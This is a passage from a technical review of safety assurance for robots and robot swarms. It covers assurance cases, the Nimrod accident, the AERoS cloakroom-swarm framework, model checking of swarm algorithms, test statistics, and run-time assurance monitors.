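Three safe landings and no failures give a belief of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.4, while 98 safe landings give 0.98 and 0.02. This separates a lack of evidence from evidence of danger, but it doesn't account for the new batteries, because landings with the wrong batteries count as much as landings with the right ones.

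Graydon and Holloway, whose work Diemert and colleagues summarise, tried to reproduce the published worked examples for several such methods. They mostly failed or got implausible results, and concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to field a critical system. The 19 practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed were also wary of numbers and preferred qualitative methods.

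Bloomfield and Rushby still see a role for subjective probabilities as a measure of how strongly evidence supports a claim, but they also require a sound argument and a search for defeaters. *Certus* (2025) instead lets engineers state their confidence in graded terms such as "high" or "very low", which a program then combines. For now, the sceptics seem to have the stronger argument. A number may help a team decide which weak point to work on next, but it would be a poor threshold for approval.

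### Evidence that updates itself

An assurance case can also become outdated. If engineers change the drone's software and forget to repeat a proof, the case will still contain the old result.

Yan and colleagues automate much of this work for robots whose control software is modelled in RoboChart, a diagram language in which every state and transition has a precise mathematical meaning. An engineer rewrites a requirement using a fill-in-the-blanks template. A program turns this into a formal assertion, which one of three verification tools checks against the RoboChart model. Another program then puts the outcome into the assurance case, replacing whatever was there before. Two of the verification tools, FDR and PRISM, are model checkers, which explore the model's states automatically. The third, Isabelle, constructs proofs and can handle some models that FDR can't, such as one of an underwater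 vehicle's safety controller with real-number parameters.

Their most detailed example is a robot that carries mail between eight offices. It starts with 20 units of charge, uses one per move and recharges four units at a time at a docking station. One requirement is that its probability of running out of power at any given office is below 0.5. PRISM confirmed this for all eight offices on a model with 643,972 states, taking about 40 seconds per office. The program then replaced the empty evidence box in the assurance case with this result.

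This requirement is very lenient, however. A robot with a 12 per cent chance of ending up stranded at each of the eight offices would pass, even though it would be stranded somewhere 96 per cent of the time. The tools check whether the model meets the requirement, but people still have to notice that the requirement is too weak.

The templates can also prove less than a reader might expect. Another of the robots looks for dangerous gas and must drop a flag when it finds some. The automatic check for this requirement compares possible sequences of events and confirms that only repeated alarms can occur between the first alarm and the flag. A robot that froze after the alarm would pass. Yan and colleagues separately require that the software never deadlock, but someone who saw only "true" beside the flag requirement could easily believe that the robot was guaranteed to drop the flag.

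Generating the assertions and inserting the evidence took less than 0.7 seconds in every example. Wording a requirement for the template takes an engineer five to ten minutes, about as long as doing the work by hand the first time. The template saves time later, when the software changes but the requirement doesn't, because the checks can run again without any rewriting.

The RoboChart models were small, with at most 25 states and 35 transitions, and Yan and colleagues have not yet tried the method at industrial scale. When a check fails, the program records the failure in the assurance case, but an engineer has to find the cause by hand. The proofs apply only to the RoboChart model, so the team needs other evidence that the real robot behaves like the model.

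### The Nimrod

The main objection to assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved. They set out to show that it is safe, so they tend to notice evidence that supports this conclusion. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this confirmation bias among the published criticisms of safety cases.

The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, killing all fourteen people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot air pipe.

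The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod with the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier, but it missed the danger. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for thirty years. They treated the case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". In Haddon-Cave's view, a careful analysis would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, and suggested calling them "risk cases".

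Independent review can help, but reviewers also need time, access to the evidence and a willingness to say no. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave found had endorsed the work without properly checking it.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest writing a counter-case, which argues that the system is not safe. This makes finding faults part of someone's job. A team told to argue that a Nimrod would catch fire would have had good reason to examine hot pipes near fuel. Such a team could still share the blind spots of the people who wrote the original case, so it would probably work best with at least some outsiders.

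Engineers can also keep testing the case after the system enters service. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators for this purpose. These measurements reveal when part of the case no longer holds. For the mine drone, a good indicator would be the flying time left in the battery at landing, which the team's argument predicts will be at least two minutes. Once the battery lasts only 18.5 minutes, a full-length flight would end with less than one minute left, and the team would learn about the bad assumption before it lost a drone. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes a way to update confidence in the argument while the system is running.

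Paterson and colleagues report a real safety case that changed in this way. An AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer had an AMLAS safety case, but its use in clinics revealed a hazard that the designers had missed. The system could correctly detect cancer in a sample but mark too little of the affected tissue. This discovery led to a re-evaluation of the original hazard analysis. Such monitoring helps most when people can notice a problem before it kills anyone, and they may not notice a fuel leak beside a hot pipe in time.

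### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

There is little direct evidence. Interviews by Diemert and colleagues show that practitioners rely mostly on peer review, defeaters and checklists to gain confidence in a case. But the 19 participants came from the researchers' own professional networks, and confidence in a case does not show that the system is safe.

Teams have applied AMLAS to emergency braking, a wildfire alert system and software that recommends treatment for sepsis. These projects show that people can carry out the process, and that it makes clinicians, software developers and safety engineers work out together what "unsafe" would mean. Paterson and colleagues claim only "some evidence of applicability" for the published studies. None of this work compares accident rates for similar systems with and without an assurance case. That comparison would be difficult because serious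 accidents are rare, and industries that adopt assurance cases often change other safety rules at the same time.

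## How is the case made for a swarm?

AERoS (Abeywickrama et al., 2023) adapts AMLAS to swarms. It covers harm that several machines cause together, which AMLAS and SACE leave out. It keeps the six stages of AMLAS but focuses on behaviour that emerges from the group, whether or not any robot uses machine learning.

Its running example is a cloakroom swarm for public events with 50 to 10,000 guests. The robots would carry jackets in small boxes through space shared with the guests. Winter, Downer and colleagues (2024), in *Applying the “SOTEC” framework of sociotechnical risk analysis*, say that this cloakroom is imaginary and that no swarm has yet worked at a real event. The robots do exist, and Jones, Milner and colleagues (2022), in *DOTS*, describe twenty of them at the University of Bristol, each costing about £1,000 to build. Each robot is a disc 25 cm across that drives underneath a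 carrier and lifts it.

### One requirement through six stages

Suppose the organisers want the robots to stay out of people's way. In the first stage, scoping, the team gathers descriptions of the venue, the robots and the swarm's purpose, along with the safety requirements from its hazard analysis. One hazard is that robots block a critical path. The team then writes safety requirements for the swarm as a whole, without mentioning how the robots will coordinate, because guests need a clear path whatever method the programmers choose. The requirement is still as vague as "do not block critical paths".

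In the second stage, the team looks for a measurable quantity that tracks the hazard, then sets a limit on it. For blocked paths, Abeywickrama and colleagues chose the 10 per cent limit on robots standing still outside the delivery site, counting a robot as stationary after 10 seconds without moving. A second requirement, that every robot outside the delivery site move at least once every 100 seconds, limits how long any one robot can be in the way. Other requirements cover collisions, human safety and the venue, which must have a dry, smooth floor with no step higher than half a centimetre. A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the team tried out all but one of them in a simulation of its laboratory, which is four metres square.

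The third stage concerns data, which in AMLAS means training data but here means what the robots can sense and what the tests must record. A robot may store at most 2 GB and may use information only from robots within five metres. Simulations must cover each kind of fault in the requirements and give every test environment equal weight. The team also defines terms. For example, a box counts as delivered only when all four of its feet are inside the delivery zone and no robot is touching it. This stage also provides measurements for the next two stages, in which the designers need performance metrics, such as deliveries per hour, and the verifiers need safety metrics, such as the percentage of stationary robots.

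In the fourth stage, the designers write the rules that each robot will follow. They can do this by hand, copy animal behaviour or let a program evolve the rules. Once the swarm performs well enough, they pass on the rules with a log explaining their choices. In the fifth stage, verifiers check the rules against the safety requirements. Abeywickrama and colleagues recommend a probabilistic model for the stationary robots, because it can show how long robots remain in each state. For a faulty wheel they prefer simulation or physical tests, because the physics is hard to model this way.

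Finally, the team installs the rules on the real robots and records how it expects reality to differ from the tests. It then tries the swarm in realistic conditions, such as a controlled storage area where the robots can't obstruct the emergency services, and keeps a way to shut down every robot at once.

As in AMLAS, each stage also fills in part of the argument, and the six completed patterns make up the swarm's safety case. For the blocked path, the team would have to use the second pattern to justify "under 10 per cent stationary" as a translation of "do not block", and the fifth to present the evidence that the swarm stays under 10 per cent. If a stage exposes a problem, the team goes back to an earlier stage.

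### When some of the robots are broken

In a large swarm, several robots may be faulty at any moment, so a requirement that applies only when everything works would often be irrelevant. AERoS therefore divides the requirements for collisions, stationary robots and human safety into three kinds. The first applies to faultless operation. The second, "graceful degradation", limits how much worse things may get when a stated share of the robots has a stated fault. The third sets the worst performance that anyone should accept. The cloakroom's requirements fit this scheme roughly as follows:

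| Measure | No faults | 10% of robots cannot communicate | Worst acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions above 0.5 m/s | Fewer than 1 a day | Less than 0.1% more | Fewer than 2 a day |
| Robots stationary outside the delivery site | Under 10% | Less than 10% more | Under 20% |
| Times a robot comes within 2 m of a person | Fewer than 10 in 1,000 seconds | Less than 10% more | Fewer than 20 in 1,000 seconds |

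The limits in the middle column also apply when half the robots have motor faults in half their wheels. This condition is odd because each robot has three wheels, and half of three is not a whole number.

The division is sensible, but some of the limits are far more precise than any test could be. Suppose that testers count n collisions in faultless operation and then run the swarm for the same time with faults. An increase of 0.1 per cent would add 0.001n collisions, while the difference between two such counts varies by chance by about √(2n). For the increase to be twice the chance variation,

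0.001n = 2√(2n), so n = 8,000,000

A swarm that has fewer than one such collision a day would need about 22,000 years to produce eight million. Fast simulation would shorten the wait, but only if the simulator reproduced collisions to within a tenth of a per cent. The simple limit of fewer than two collisions a day is much more useful, because a team could find out within weeks if a swarm was breaking it.

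### Where the thresholds come from

Abeywickrama and colleagues say they considered the hazards, the metrics available and what was realistic given the system's specification. The specification seems to have had a lot of influence. Under the requirements, a robot must weigh less than 3 kg, accelerate at less than 4 m/s² and carry less than 2 kg. On the data sheet that Jones and colleagues published the year before, the robot weighs 3 kg, accelerates at up to 4 m/s² and lifts up to 2 kg. The limits describe a robot the laboratory already had, although taken literally they exclude it, because its figures equal the limits instead of falling below them.

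The limits on weight and acceleration are meant to keep collision forces "within acceptable bounds", but the requirements never specify those bounds. Acceleration is also not a very good proxy for collision force, which depends mainly on the robot's speed and on how much the two surfaces give. A loaded robot with a total mass of 5 kg has about 0.6 joules of kinetic energy at 0.5 m/s and 10 joules at its top speed of 2 m/s, but the collision requirement counts a collision at either speed as one high-impact collision. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite no injury data for the 0.5 m/s threshold.

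At least one limit also seems to conflict with the swarm's job. If returning a coat brings a robot within two metres of its owner, a swarm allowed nine such approaches in 1,000 seconds needs about an hour and a half to serve 50 guests, and almost 13 days to serve 10,000. The limit may be fine for the small laboratory arena, but a large event would need a different one, with its own justification.

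None of this is unusual in a first example, and Abeywickrama and colleagues present the figures only as illustrations. But a requirement can look well founded simply because it contains a number, so a reviewer should ask what would happen to a person if the swarm only just met it.

### Does a safe average protect one guest?

Four of these robots fit side by side in a doorway a metre wide. In a swarm of 41 or more, four robots are less than 10 per cent, so they could block a fire exit and the swarm would still meet its requirement. Under the separate rule about movement, they could stay there for up to 100 seconds. A percentage limit also permits more stationary robots as the swarm grows, although the exits stay the same size.

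The limit on approaches has a similar weakness. It applies to the swarm's total across all people, so all nine permitted approaches could be to the same small child.

Other requirements apply to each robot and protect individuals more directly. Within three metres of a guest, a robot must travel at less than 0.25 m/s. Near a trained worker the limit is 0.5 m/s, and it applies only within two metres. A robot can obey these rules only if it knows where people are and which of them are staff. Its laser sensors have a range of three metres. If it is moving at 2 m/s when it first detects a guest at that distance, and brakes at 4 m/s², it travels

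(2² − 0.25²) / (2 × 4) ≈ 0.49 metres

before it is slow enough. It therefore breaks the rule for about half a metre, even with an instant reaction. To comply, it must either move slowly wherever a guest might appear or learn about the guest in some other way.

Abeywickrama and colleagues chose the second option, requiring everyone in the area to carry a device that tells the robots where they are. This was the only requirement the team did not test in simulation. Winter and colleagues consider what could happen if the robots fail to locate people without Bluetooth phones, and suggest that the operator might have to keep such people out. That would be difficult at a public event, where children may not have phones and guests' batteries may have run out.

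The group measures are still useful, because no rule for a single robot would reveal a growing traffic jam. But they need to be combined with limits for individual people and particular places. The same researchers later moved in that direction in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which applied requirements from AERoS to five robots fetching three carriers. It added a zone in front of the fire exit that no robot may enter, and a buffer around that zone that may hold only one robot at a time. The swarm broke the new rule both in simulation and with real robots, which gave the designers a specific fault to fix. With only five robots, the old 10 per cent limit means that none may stand still.

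### What AERoS leaves out

Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge that they do not work through an example of the whole process. They give detailed requirements for the cloakroom, but only the first of the six argument patterns and no finished safety case. The 2024 study adds test evidence but does not complete the argument. Abeywickrama and colleagues also leave out robots that adapt individually through machine learning. They suggest using AMLAS for those, although it suits controllers that no longer learn better than robots that keep learning in service.

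In their hazard model, which is also simple, a fault in one robot spreads to its neighbours and then becomes a hazard for the whole swarm, although they warn that the real sequence would be more complex. Winter and colleagues, several of whom also worked on AERoS, criticise this kind of analysis for concentrating on technical chains of events and probabilities. They worked through 24 ways the cloakroom could fail, many of which begin with people. In one, a lone operator misses a warning after nine hours on duty. In another, the company rewards the number of containers collected, so staff put each item in its own container and create extra traffic.

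The AERoS requirements specify that one trained person should monitor 5 to 20 robots, but they don't limit that person's hours. Winter and colleagues propose limiting shifts or adding a second operator. Most of their proposals are goals without thresholds, and the team relied on the swarm's own engineers to judge which failures were plausible. The proposals are still a useful addition to the hazard list, especially for a system whose safety case assumes that someone is monitoring it.

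### The Bristol checklist

The ten questions from Hunt and Hauert are broader but less demanding than AERoS. The first four are whether the use is ethical, whether it is legal, whether anyone could analyse a failure afterwards and whether users can stop unwanted behaviour. The other six cover physical harm, harmful behaviour and security, with one question on each for a single robot and one for the swarm.

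Hunt and Hauert illustrate the questions with 100 imaginary "bubblebots", small floating robots that look for pollution in a harbour and display what they find with coloured lights. A seabird might swallow a single robot, or the whole group might collect in one place and damage a boat. Someone could hack one robot, or mislead them all by putting a fake pollutant in the water. The questions overlap on purpose, so that a team that misses a hazard under one heading may find it under another.

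AERoS has no security requirements for the cloakroom, and using the checklist would quickly reveal this. But Hunt and Hauert require only that engineers answer each question on the checklist "satisfactorily", and they give no test for what is satisfactory. A team could use the checklist to find hazards and then use AERoS to turn them into requirements and evidence.

*On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) builds the ten questions into a plan for a swarm's whole life. Local people and regulators can reject the idea before design starts. Once the swarm is in service, a governance board can order changes to it and supervises it closely during a probationary period. This oversight covers the time after release, which AERoS largely leaves out.

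Winfield and colleagues knew of no commercial swarm in service, so nobody has tried the plan on one. Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol also co-wrote the checklist, AERoS and both later cloakroom studies. Her involvement makes the work unusually consistent, but no team independent of Bristol has yet shown that it can use AERoS to reach a sound decision.

### A rival approach from aviation

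*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) starts from the harm and uses aviation's severity classes to set the limits. Its example is a swarm of search-and-rescue drones flying out of the operator's sight over a thinly populated area. It classes an uncontrolled crash of one drone as hazardous, which limits such crashes to one in ten million flight hours, and a collision involving several drones as catastrophic. If the cloakroom's robots work ten hours a day, their limit on hard collisions is about a million times looser than the crash limit. Some of that gap is reasonable, because a slow 3 kg robot is much less dangerous than a falling drone.

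The two papers also differ in which part of the system has to be trustworthy. Abeywickrama and colleagues try to show that the group behaves acceptably. Giacomossi and colleagues assume that the swarm's coordination software may misbehave, and assign it only DAL D. They put stricter requirements on each drone's flight controls and on a separate safety monitor, which must meet DAL B. The monitor rates the drone's navigation, propulsion and communications as nominal, degraded or failed. The drone broadcasts these ratings so that healthy neighbours can take over its tasks.

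This makes the argument easier to fit into existing aviation practice, but it relies heavily on failures being independent. Giacomossi and colleagues give each drone two navigation channels, each failing about once in 10,000 hours, and multiply the rates to get one double failure in 100 million hours. If 1 per cent of the failures in one channel also disabled the other, the rate would be one double failure in a million hours, ten times the limit. Drones can also fail together. The monitor makes a drone land when its satellite positioning becomes unreliable, so interference across the search area could force the whole swarm to land at once, wherever each drone was.

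The ratings detect broken parts, so they suit hazards that begin with a failing drone. They would help little in the cloakroom, where four working robots could block the fire exit. The proposal is also still conceptual. Giacomossi and colleagues support it with reliability calculations and a described scenario, and leave building the hardware, verifying the software and flying the drones to future work.

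## What can be proved or tested about a swarm in advance?

In the fifth stage of AERoS, verifiers check a swarm's rules against its safety requirements before the rules are deployed. They can run simulations, test a few robots in a laboratory or look for a mathematical proof. Each simulation or trial follows only one sequence of events, so a swarm that passes many of them can still fail. A proof can cover every possible sequence, but only for a simplified model of the swarm, which may leave out the conditions that cause a real failure.

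### Checking every path

Model checking automates this kind of proof. An engineer describes the system as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and writes the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements containing words such as "always" and "eventually". A program then explores every state the system can reach. If it finds a way to break the requirement, it usually returns a counterexample, the sequence of steps that leads to the failure.

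In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012) checked the alpha algorithm, a simple rule for keeping a swarm together by radio. A robot drives forward while it can detect enough neighbours. If the number falls below a threshold, which suggests that the robot is leaving the swarm, it turns round. Once back in contact, it turns in a random direction so that the robots don't all bunch together. The requirement was that no robot loses contact for good.

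The robots move on a 5 by 5 grid, which keeps the model finite. Opposite edges of the grid join, so a robot that leaves at the top reappears at the bottom. Each robot has 25 possible positions, four directions and two modes of movement, which makes 200 combinations. Two robots have 200² = 40,000 joint states, and three have 8 million.

The requirement held with two robots moving at the same time, but with three the model checker found a counterexample. In it, two robots head north together while the third heads south. The third soon loses contact and turns round to follow them, but never catches up because all three move at the same speed. The other two never turn back because they are still in contact with each other. Dixon and colleagues reproduced this behaviour in a simulation and proved that a failure of this type on one grid also occurs on every larger grid.

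Julien Nembrini had already noticed the flaw and designed an improved rule, the beta algorithm. The beacon-seeking swarm that he and Winfield analysed for faults used this neighbour-counting rule.

The result also depended on an assumption about timing. When the model let robots move one at a time, even two of them could lose each other permanently, because one could travel a long way before the other reacted. Real robots move at nearly the same speed and check their contacts several times per step, so Dixon and colleagues attributed these failures to the model. Somebody has to examine each such counterexample to decide whether to repair the robots or the model. It is more dangerous for the model to leave out a real fault, because the requirement then passes and there is no counterexample to examine.

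### A robot with six states

Many questions about swarms don't have a yes-or-no answer. For example, robots will sometimes get in people's way, and the organisers of an event need to know how often. For such questions, a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM, which checked the mail robot's battery, uses models in which each move between states has a probability.

The cloakroom robot in the 2024 study by Abeywickrama and colleagues has six states. It can be searching for a carrier, picking one up or dropping one off, and each of these has a matching state for avoiding an obstacle in the meantime. Suppose that a searching robot has a 20 per cent chance at each step of having to avoid something, and otherwise an even chance of finding a carrier. It then starts a pick-up with probability 0.4, keeps searching with probability 0.4 and goes into avoidance with probability 0.2. If avoidance takes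 one further step before the search resumes, the probability pₖ that the robot starts a pick-up within k steps is

pₖ = 0.4 + 0.4pₖ₋₁ + 0.2pₖ₋₂

The probability is 0.4 for one step, 0.56 for two and about 0.70 for three. These figures are invented, but PRISM does the same kind of calculation for much larger models. It can also calculate the probability of an unwanted event, such as a robot entering a forbidden zone within a given time.

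### Counting robots instead of tracking them

A model of the whole swarm normally needs a separate state for every combination of its robots' states. Five robots with six states each have 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations, and fifty have about 8 × 10³⁸. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours* (Konur, Dixon and Fisher, 2010) puts the largest models that PRISM could analyse at about 10¹⁰ states, a limit that 13 of these robots would exceed.

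The robots are identical, however, so it often doesn't matter which of them is doing what. A counting abstraction records only how many robots are in each state. For N robots and six states, the number of possible counts is

(N + 1)(N + 2)(N + 3)(N + 4)(N + 5) / 120

| Robots | Combinations if the model tracks each robot | Combinations if it only counts them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,776 | 252 |
| 13 | about 13 billion | 8,568 |
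| 50 | about 8 × 10³⁸ | 3,478,761 |

Konur and colleagues used counting to study swarms of 100 to 500 robots that gather food and bring it to a nest. They found a probability of 0.59 that the swarm's energy would stay at or above its starting level after the first 2,000 seconds. But they let the chance of finding food take any value from 0 to 1, and the swarm loses energy when that chance is below 0.5. The result therefore depends as much on this assumption as on the robots' rules.

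Their model also makes a simplification that counting robots does not require. At each step it moves the average number of robots from one state to another, rounded to a whole robot. If 20 robots are searching and each has a 5 per cent chance of finding food, the model moves exactly one. In reality, there is a 36 per cent chance that none finds any and an 8 per cent chance that three or more do. This may hardly affect the swarm's energy over several hours, but it matters for safety, because robots block a doorway when unusually many are there at once.

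Even exact counts don't identify individual robots. If a count shows one stationary robot for ten minutes, it could be a different robot every few seconds or the same broken one throughout. Counts alone therefore can't show whether a robot has exceeded the cloakroom's 100-second limit on standing still.

Counting the robots in each state also discards their positions. Five searching robots produce the same count whether they are spread around the room or lined up in front of the fire exit. Engineers can keep some of this information by dividing the room into zones and counting the robots in each state and zone. With three zones, for example, there are 18 categories instead of six. Five robots then have 26,334 possible counts, which is manageable, but fifty have about 3 × 10¹⁵, far beyond the limit that Konur and colleagues gave.

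### Proofs for any number of robots

In the 2020 talk *Verifying Autonomous Robots*, Dixon asked how anyone can be sure that a property verified for n robots still holds for n + 1. This is a serious concern, since the alpha algorithm works with two robots and fails with three. It could in principle work again with thirty, because a stray robot would have more neighbours to find.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, developed a way to check whether a requirement holds for swarms of every size at once. Their model tracks one or a few robots exactly. For the others, it records only which states contain at least one robot, so its size doesn't depend on the number of robots. If the requirement holds in this model, it holds for larger swarms of any size.

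If the requirement fails in the model, the result is inconclusive, because the model allows some combinations of events that no actual swarm could produce. The program then searches for a cutoff, a swarm size beyond which adding robots never changes the answer. Once it finds one, it needs to check only the sizes up to the cutoff.

For the alpha algorithm on a 5 by 5 grid, the program took about nine minutes to find a cutoff of three. It took another 15 seconds to check the three-robot swarm, which failed the requirement. Because three is the cutoff, every swarm of three or more robots running the alpha algorithm on that grid also fails. Checking one size after another could not have proved this, and the program could not finish checking even seven robots.

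The method has substantial limits. Kouvaros and Lomuscio say their assumptions cover only a small fraction of possible swarm systems. Their model leaves out collision avoidance, so any number of robots can occupy the same square. Some swarms also have no cutoff, so the search for one may never end.

Better programming can't remove all of these limits, because the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case. In *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017) studied robots that move between a finite number of places arranged in a circle. They proved that safety is decidable if all the robots move in step, but undecidable in general if each moves at its own pace. Most real swarms have no shared clock to keep them in step. The paper also identifies a class of algorithms for which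 safety remains decidable when each robot moves at its own pace.

*A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2022) extends the any-number approach to robots that act partly at random. This problem is also undecidable in general, so the paper's program, built on PRISM, can settle only some cases. All these methods need rules simple enough to write as a small set of states, so a controller with a neural network needs other techniques.

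### Timing in real robot software

A grid model also omits most of what happens inside a robot's software. Many robots use ROS 2, a framework in which separate programs exchange messages about what the sensors detect and where the robot should go. Messages may arrive too late or pile up faster than a program can handle them. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes reusable models of ROS 2 components that Dust and colleagues created for the model checker UPPAAL. Engineers can use these models, which are timed automata (state machines with clocks), to check how long a program takes to respond and whether its message queue can overflow.

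Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, modelled timing and movement together. Five robots cross a map of 50 by 50 squares on intersecting routes. A central map server plans the routes, so this is a fleet and not a true swarm. Each square is 0.255 metres wide, and in most of the tests the robots scan for obstacles every 0.1 seconds. Trinh and colleagues require every move to last longer than two scans, so that a robot can't cross a square on out-of-date information. This limits its speed to

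0.255 / (2 × 0.1) = 1.275 metres per second

The squares also have to be small compared with the robots, which are 0.4 metres across. With larger squares, two robots could pass through each other between steps of the model without the program detecting a collision.

Trinh and colleagues describe six combinations of speeds and other settings. In three of them, the model checker explored between 15,747 and 20,554 states and found no collision, and all 15 runs of a matching ROS 2 simulation passed. In the other three, the model checker found a possible collision, and the simulation failed two, three and five times out of five.

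In the combination that failed only twice, all five robots travelled at 0.5 metres per second, well below the limit, and waited equally long before looking for another route, so they tended to reach crossings together. If the true chance of a collision in each run were 40 per cent, five simulations would show no collision about 8 per cent of the time. The model checker found the problem because it tries every order of events that the model allows.

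The largest reported case had ten robots and 434,615 states. Adding robots or lengthening the routes exhausted a laptop's 16 GB of memory. The researchers had also adjusted the model until it behaved like their own ROS 2 program, and they compared it with simulations, not physical robots. The agreement is good evidence that the model represents the program, but it provides no evidence about physical problems such as slipping wheels or a dirty sensor.

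### The cloakroom in simulation and reality

The 2024 cloakroom study included physical robots, in an arena 3.7 metres square. Abeywickrama and colleagues ran 1,000 simple simulations, ten detailed ones that included friction and collisions, and five trials with the real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. They also built PRISM models from the simulation data and checked about 55 properties.

At every level, the robots broke the fire-exit rule. The detailed simulation and the physical trials also measured how long they spent in the forbidden zone and in the buffer around it:

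| Average time in a 200-second run | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the forbidden zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot in the buffer | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
| A single robot in the buffer | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

The real robots ran the same code as the simulated ones but did worse on all three measures. Their figures were about 1.6, 4 and 2.6 times the simulated ones, so no single correction factor would have predicted them. Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute the difference to the robots' random movements and to small inaccuracies that build up during a run. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only five physical trials and the tracking cameras sometimes could not detect a robot under a carrier, once for 22.8 seconds.

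Still, the simulation revealed the fault with little effort, and the designers could respond by, for example, putting a radio beacon at the exit for the robots to avoid. Using the simulation to approve a swarm would be riskier. If a rule had allowed robots up to 60 seconds in the zone, this swarm would have passed in simulation but failed in reality.

The formal verification by Abeywickrama and colleagues covered every path through their model, but not every behaviour of the robots. They sampled the simple simulations at every fiftieth step, averaged the results of all 1,000 runs and sorted the resulting probabilities into five bands. They then used PRISM to check a model built from these averages. If four robots had blocked the exit for 200 seconds in one of the 1,000 runs, the averaged data would show only an extra 0.2 seconds per run. Anything that never happened in the simulations would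 be missing from the model. The grid model of the alpha algorithm represents movement much more crudely, but it is built directly from the robots' rules, so it includes every move that those rules allow on the grid.

The PRISM analysis also showed that the simulated robots spent more time avoiding things than searching for carriers or moving them. In a more crowded room, they might keep dodging one another and never finish a delivery, a condition engineers call livelock. Abeywickrama and colleagues plan to add random time limits to the avoidance states to prevent this.

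Dixon describes a similar experience with a robot that hands table legs to a person. Simulation showed that the robot sometimes dropped a leg, which the formal model had not included. Trials with ten people then showed that its sensors sometimes failed to register a hand that was in the right place, which neither the model nor the simulation had included. Each method exposed something the others had missed. That is a good reason to use all of them, but also to expect further unforeseen problems in service.

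### What a clean test record is worth

If a swarm's true chance of failing a trial is p, its probability of passing all n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This probability falls to 5 per cent when pn = ln 20, or about 3. If the swarm passes every trial, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that p is below about 3/n, because a swarm with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in over 95 per cent of such test programmes. This is different from a 95 per cent chance that the swarm is safe.

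| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45 per cent |
| 10 | 26 per cent |
| 100 | 3 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.3 per cent |

The shortcut 3/n is too pessimistic for the smallest numbers of trials, so the table uses the exact formula. Even if all five physical cloakroom trials had gone perfectly, the swarm's true failure rate could still have been almost one in two. Physical trials on this scale are useful for checking a simulator, but they provide very little evidence about rare accidents.

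By the same calculation, with hours in place of trials, it would take 30 million failure-free hours to support aviation's limit for hazardous failures, or about 3,400 years of flight for a single drone. One failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours, even if the failure was bad luck.

Simulated runs cost much less than runs with real robots. In statistical model checking, a computer runs a model many times and estimates how often a property holds. *AS2FM* (2025) brings this method to ROS 2 systems. Three million runs without a failure would support an upper limit of one failure per million runs, but only for the model. A team can't apply that limit to the real robots without evidence that the failure occurs about as often in the simulator as it does in reality.

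### When robots can pool their hours

A fleet can log thirty million hours far sooner than one drone, but the total is meaningful only if the drones' hours can be added together. For failures of individual drones, such as a motor stopping, they can be added if the drones have the same design and software, fly in conditions like those they will meet in service, and don't affect one another's chances of failing. Sharing software doesn't rule out adding the hours, because it is part of what makes the drones samples of the same product.

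Test hours provide less evidence, however, when drones share the same surroundings. Suppose a programming mistake makes drones crash in a type of gust that occurs about once in 1,000 hours. One drone flying for 1,000 hours has a 63 per cent chance of meeting such a gust. A hundred drones flying side by side for ten hours also log 1,000 drone-hours, but their chance is only about 1 per cent, because they all experience the same ten hours of weather. Testers would learn much more by flying the drones at different times and places.

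If a failure involves the whole swarm, such as all twenty drones gathering in one gully, an hour of flight by the swarm counts as one hour, not twenty. A team also cannot simply add hours from swarms of different sizes, because behaviour can change with size, as it does for the alpha algorithm between two robots and three. A software change restarts the count unless the team can show that the change does not affect that failure.

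A single swarm that ran day and night for a year without such a failure would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about one per 2,900 hours. Any stricter claim would need more swarms flying independently, a proof about the rules, or a monitor that can intervene during flight.

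## Can a simple monitor keep an unverified controller safe?

Run-time assurance places a trusted monitor between an untrusted controller and the machine it controls. The controller runs the machine as long as its commands are safe. Just before they would become unsafe, the monitor switches control to a backup. Engineers can then concentrate their proofs and tests on the monitor and the backup, which are usually much simpler than the controller.

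*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the unverified controller was a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system, in service for less than two years, rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

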